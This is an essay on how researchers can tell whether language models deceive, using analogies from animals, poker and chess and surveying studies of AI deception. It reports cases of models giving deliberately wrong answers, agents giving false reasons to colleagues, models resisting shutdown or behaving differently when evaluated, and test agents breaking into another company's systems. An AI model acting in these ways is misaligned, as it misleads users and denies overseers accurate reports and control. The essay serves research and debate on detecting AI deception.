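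A dog whines at the back door as if it needs to relieve itself, then runs out to play when its owner opens the door. The owner has a false belief, and the dog benefits from it. But the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door open, which would make this conditioned deception. Unlike the stick insect's disguise, the whining depends on the situation, but it needn't depend on what the dog thinks its owner believes.

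A poker player with a bad hand makes a large bet, hoping that his opponent will think the hand is good and fold. This is tactical deception because he makes the bet for the effect he expects it to have on someone else's mind. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and the bluff costs him £50, which he will lose if his opponent calls. He gains on average only if the chance of a fold, *p*, satisfies 100*p* > 50(1 − *p*), so *p* must be more than one third. If he learns that his opponent never folds, or has seen his cards, he should stop bluffing.

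Smith and colleagues recommend separating the conditioned kind from the tactical kind by changing what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, the dog's owner could show scepticism by folding their arms. If the dog goes on whining just the same, that suggests conditioning, but if it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have learned that whining doesn't work on people with folded arms. A better test would use a sign of scepticism that is new to the dog, so that it couldn't have learned what usually follows.

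We can test language models in the same way. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to get Alice to believe anything, and we could check by having her mention that she already knows the right answer. If the model still gives her a wrong answer, the name is probably just a trigger.

Smith and his co-authors care most about what they call strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They think other kinds of deception can also do harm. A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users can do a lot of damage, but its developers can measure the flattery and train the model to do less of it without deciding what it intends. That approach is less reliable with a system that can detect when developers are measuring it and behaves better then.

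We can apply all of these tests without looking inside the dog, the poker player or the model, but we need to know roughly what each of them wants.

### When we know neither the beliefs nor the goals

We can often predict what someone will do from what she believes and wants, and we can often work out what she believes from what she wants and does. We usually have a good idea of what animals want, such as food, safety or a mate. A fox that digs in one corner of a field probably thinks there is something to eat there.

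Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model, we know the action but are often unsure about both the belief and the goal. Saying that the model's goal is to reduce its errors in training is like saying that a fox's goal is to spread its genes. That may explain why the fox is as it is, but the fox isn't thinking about spreading its genes when it digs.

A model that only holds conversations also gives us less evidence of what it believes than a person does. If a man says he has no money and then buys a yacht, we can compare what he did with what he said. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its statements to compare, and it isn't obvious which of them reflects its belief.

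Suppose a computer shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, when the specification sheet it was given says 8. It might have misread the sheet, or it might have picked up a habit in training of saying "16" about laptops like this one. Or it might know that the answer is 8 but say 16, either to make a sale or because it takes the conversation to be a story in which it plays a dishonest salesman. All four explanations fit what it said, but each gives us reason to expect different behavior if we change the situation.

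| Why it said "16" | The customer says that she wants no more than 8 | It has to choose software that will run on the laptop | Someone tells it that any role-play is over and asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the sheet | Says 16 | Chooses software that needs 16 | Says 16 |
| It has a habit | Says 16 | Chooses software that needs 8 | Says 16 |
| It is lying to make a sale | Says 8 | Chooses software that needs 8 | Says 16 |
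| It is playing a dishonest salesman | Says 8 | Chooses software that needs 8 | Says 8 |

The three tests together separate all four, though no single test does. The choice of software is useful because it is an action and not another statement, and Smith and his colleagues hope for similar evidence from agents that write and run programs. But each prediction relies on further assumptions. A liar might say "8" in the last test because it thinks the customer has caught it lying, and it would then look like an actor. We could add another test to rule this out, but that test would also rely on assumptions.

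Experiments with real models run into the same difficulties. In one test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret agent guarding classified documents and that there had been an incident nobody else knew about. The President then asked whether everything was secure. Gemini assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect instructions like these in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. The question itself may have suggested that answer, but if Gemini took the scene to be fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive the President.

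In another experiment, Smith and his colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to get it to say anything else. By contrast, telling a model that it could stop role-playing almost always ended performances like the secret agent's. When the researchers told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the act more easily, so they concluded that the original wording had probably changed what it believed and that it wasn't just obeying instructions. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and judging it against what Gemini says about itself on other occasions would wrongly classify it as a lie.

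When a user told a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, to reply with a single letter and said that the right answer would help him cause harm, it gave a wrong one. It often added that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt his plans. Someone trying to deceive him would have kept that quiet. The wrong answer may have been an attempt to refuse within the rules, though it may also have been an attempt to deceive him that failed because the model could not suppress the explanation.

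Sometimes the evidence leaves a question open because there is nothing more to find out. If a man says that he left his keycard at home, he may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in his coat, and we needn't attribute either belief to him. There is more to find out about whether the shop's assistant was lying or mistaken, because the two explanations lead to different behaviour, and the customer has good reason to care which is right.

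### Would looking inside settle it?

Looking for the relevant belief or intention inside the system might not let us avoid all these tests. In a well-known example from Dennett, a programmer said that a rival's chess program wanted to get its queen out early. Knowing this would help anyone playing against the program, but the program contained nothing like the instruction "get the queen out early".

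A chess program might favor positions in which its pieces have more available moves. After each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares, White's queen has four moves, but it would have thirteen if it moved to the edge of the board. A knight's usual first move only takes it from three available moves to five. So the program will tend to bring its queen out early, although its instructions treat the queen like any other piece.

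Fodor responded to examples like this by arguing that a thought can't cause anything unless the system explicitly represents it. On his view, the program has no desire about its queen, and the programmer was describing a regularity in its play. But we can improve on the programmer's description without settling this dispute. In a position where bringing the queen out would give it fewer moves, the program should leave it on its starting square. So it is more accurate to say that the program wants its pieces to have plenty of moves, and part of the program does correspond to that desire.

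Sometimes there may be no matching part under any description. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way and reveals an attack by another. These moves tend to be strong because the piece that moves can make a second threat, and the opponent may be unable to answer both. A program that searches through possible moves and replies will therefore choose discovered attacks quite often. It doesn't need a component for recognising them, because it finds them through the same general search that produces all its other moves.

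A model's deceptions might be like this. If they had no component in common, a detector that looked for one would miss them. Smith and his co-authors don't think it very likely that language models work exactly this way, but they think it more realistic than Block's machine, which would contain nothing to find. They also noted in 2025 that models still had to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, so reading that reasoning was often enough to catch them. They didn't expect this to last.

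A model could deceive without having a "deception" component. Suppose a program compares many possible replies, estimates what the listener would believe after each, and picks the one that leaves her with the most useful false belief. No part of it could be labelled "deception", but it would be strange to deny that it deceives her. A researcher looking inside a model would do better to ask whether its choice of reply depends on an estimate of what the listener will believe.

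Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of taking an internal state that correlates with deception for an intention to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) took two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception and tested them on text in which nobody was deceiving anyone, such as sarcastic remarks, a game in which only wrong answers were allowed, and an actor rehearsing a liar's lines. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. They seem to have learned to detect falsehoods, or the kind of situation in which people lie.

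### Four criteria for an internal belief

To avoid this mistake with beliefs, we need to say what an internal state must do to count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that each criterion is limited on its own. A state could meet one of them without being a belief.

| Criterion | Roughly, what to check | What might pass this test alone |
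|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects that the model knows well, does the state separate true sentences from false ones? | A state that tracks what most people would say |
| Coherence | Does it treat "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" as opposites? | A state that tracks what is true in a certain novel |
| Uniformity | Does it work in the same way for geography, chemistry and cookery? | A state that tracks how long a sentence is |
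| Use | Does the model rely on it in deciding what to say or do? | A state that makes "yes" more likely whatever the question |

Accuracy is only a starting requirement, because beliefs can be false. If a state doesn't separate truths from falsehoods even on subjects where the model nearly always answers correctly, there is little reason to think it records what the model believes. Once we have found a state that separates them, we can use it to look for false beliefs on other subjects.

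The criteria also combine the two kinds of evidence that interpretationists and representationalists emphasise. Researchers have to look inside the model to find the state, but they can only tell whether the model uses it by changing it and observing the model's behaviour. Smith and his co-authors, who lean towards interpretationism, think that an explicit representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. The claim that it might be enough is quite plausible if the representation has to meet all four criteria, but much less plausible for just any representation, since a model can represent things that it doesn't believe.

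Suppose we found a state like this in the shop's assistant, and it indicated 8 gigabytes when the assistant said 16. That would be good evidence against a misreading. But it wouldn't tell us whether the assistant was lying, acting or following a habit, because in all three cases it has the right information. We would know what the assistant believed but not what its goal was. Nobody has criteria for an internal intention as clear as those for a belief. They may be harder to produce, because we can check a model's beliefs about capital cities against an atlas but have nothing similar for its goals.

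Words like "nausea" and "mental imagery" require evidence about the mechanism because of what they mean. "Deception" may require it for a different reason. We could often expose a clumsy liar by changing what the listener knows or wants, but a skilful liar who recognised the test would answer as an honest person does. We would then need to look inside because we could no longer tell the two apart by their behaviour, even if deception is a fairly shallow concept.

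### The dispute over mentalistic words

Some researchers think their colleagues use words like "deceive" far too freely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on whether AI systems "scheme" (secretly pursue goals their developers don't share) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn a language. When he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been giving Nim hints without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Terrace concluded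 that Nim might only have learned that making lots of signs got him what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has similar faults. For example, one group showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each one came from a test. The models did better than chance, and the researchers reported that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield's group replies that a program which can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. This is a good objection to how the researchers described the result. But a model that can recognise a test in a transcript might also recognise one it is taking, and we could find out by checking whether it behaves differently in tests.

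They also suggest replacing the alarming story in an experiment with a harmless one. Some researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also give it a conflicting instruction to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on, these researchers say it resists shutdown. Suppose we told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better. If it sometimes recommended the other, nobody would call it rebellious. The comparison shows that the shutdown result may be about conflicting instructions in general, rather than anything like a wish to survive. That doesn't make the result unimportant, since it matters more whether a model shuts down than which dessert it recommends.

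Like Morgan with his canon, Summerfield and his co-authors want researchers to rule out simpler explanations before using a word that implies a more sophisticated one. They admit that mentalistic language is often hard to avoid and don't want to ban it, but they want researchers to say what a word requires and then show that the system meets the requirement. Deception, for instance, requires a system to mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate record of the truth.

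Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something under certain conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has effects that matter, such as leaving people with false beliefs. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the model does it. They say that claims that a model intended something need causal-mechanistic evidence, and that researchers often make such claims from behaviour alone.

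Even behavioural evidence can depend heavily on how researchers apply a label. Gupta and his co-authors used other language models to judge how many answers in one set were "misaligned", roughly meaning harmful or hostile to people. The figure ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged the answers and what cut-off the researchers chose.

Causal-mechanistic evidence can come from outside the model. Gupta and his colleagues accept a cause in the prompt or the training as well as an internal one, provided that researchers show its effect by changing it. For example, one group reported that models sabotaged attempts to switch them off, which sounded like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that much of this behavior came from unclear instructions and the models' tendency to finish their tasks. Researchers can test that explanation by rewriting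 the instructions.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend the use of mentalistic words. They set up a simulated company in which AI agents decided which employees would work on which task. The agents of two employees, Alice and Carol, learned from private messages that both women wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. One of them had to work with him. The agents had instructions to keep such things confidential, but another agent kept pressing them for their reasons. Among agents using models with publicly available weights, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons.

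Taraz and his co-authors say that the agents deceived their colleagues, but they define deception without mentioning intention, as systematically trying to make someone believe something false. They also say that agents have goals, because if we work out from the first half of a run what an agent is trying to achieve, we can forecast the second half far better than we could otherwise. They make no claim about whether the agents have the mental states that these words would imply in a person.

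This is a reasonable defence of goals as a shallow concept. They base it on their experience of the runs rather than a forecasting score, which would be easy to measure. We could show people the first half of each run, tell only some of them what goal the agent seemed to have, and compare how well the two groups predicted the rest. We should also compare the goal with a plainer summary, such as "it keeps repeating whatever it said last", because the goal adds nothing if that summary helps people predict just as well.

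The defence doesn't answer Summerfield's complaint about deception, because we can't infer from an agent's goal whether it kept an accurate record of the truth. The written reasoning in *Trilemma* shows that this requirement can be hard to apply. Before making a false claim, 20 agents noted that it was false. In 18 of these cases the agent then argued itself out of the doubt, and 12 of the agents ended up treating the claim as true. If an agent knows that a claim is false, persuades itself otherwise and then makes the claim, we can reasonably say that it deceived its colleagues or that it had first deceived itself. If deception is defined by what the agent privately believes, the verdict depends on when we assess that belief.

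### Choosing between two motives

Claims about why a system did something are often the hardest to support, even when everyone agrees on what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) whether the agents were trying to steal the test answers or find out how the scoring worked, and judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring.

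Either motive would explain a break-in, so the break-in alone can't show which one the agents had. We can also look at what agents write to themselves or to each other, and a plan written before the act is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a hint changed models' answers, and the models often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. Some evidence is also lost if we read only the last few lines, as we would then miss the doubts that some agents talked themselves out of.

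What an agent does next may be more informative. A burglar who wants jewellery leaves once he has it, while one looking for a letter keeps opening drawers. An agent that only wanted the answers should stop investigating the scoring once it has them, and an agent that wanted to understand the scoring might ignore the answers.

A better test is to remove one of the supposed motives and run the experiment again, as Taraz and colleagues did in one variation. Alice's colleague George asked for her help at four o'clock, the only time Bob could meet her. Her agent could accept George's request and then tell everyone she was busy. When Alice had a private reason to avoid Bob, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol gave this excuse in 8 out of 10 runs. When she had no such reason, agents usually suggested moving George's meeting. So they didn't generally regard that meeting as fixed, and the best explanation for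 the excuse is that they wanted to keep Alice away from Bob.

This is good evidence for a motive, obtained without looking inside any model. It works because the researchers could change one thing and keep everything else the same. Investigators who arrive after an incident can't do that with the original event, though they may be able to recreate it. For a break-in like the one in July, investigators could make the answers freely available in one version of the test and publish how the scoring works in another. If agents stopped breaking in only when they already knew how the scoring worked, that would support METR's conclusion. If either change alone stopped them, they probably just wanted a high score, and there might be no good answer as to which of the two they were really after.
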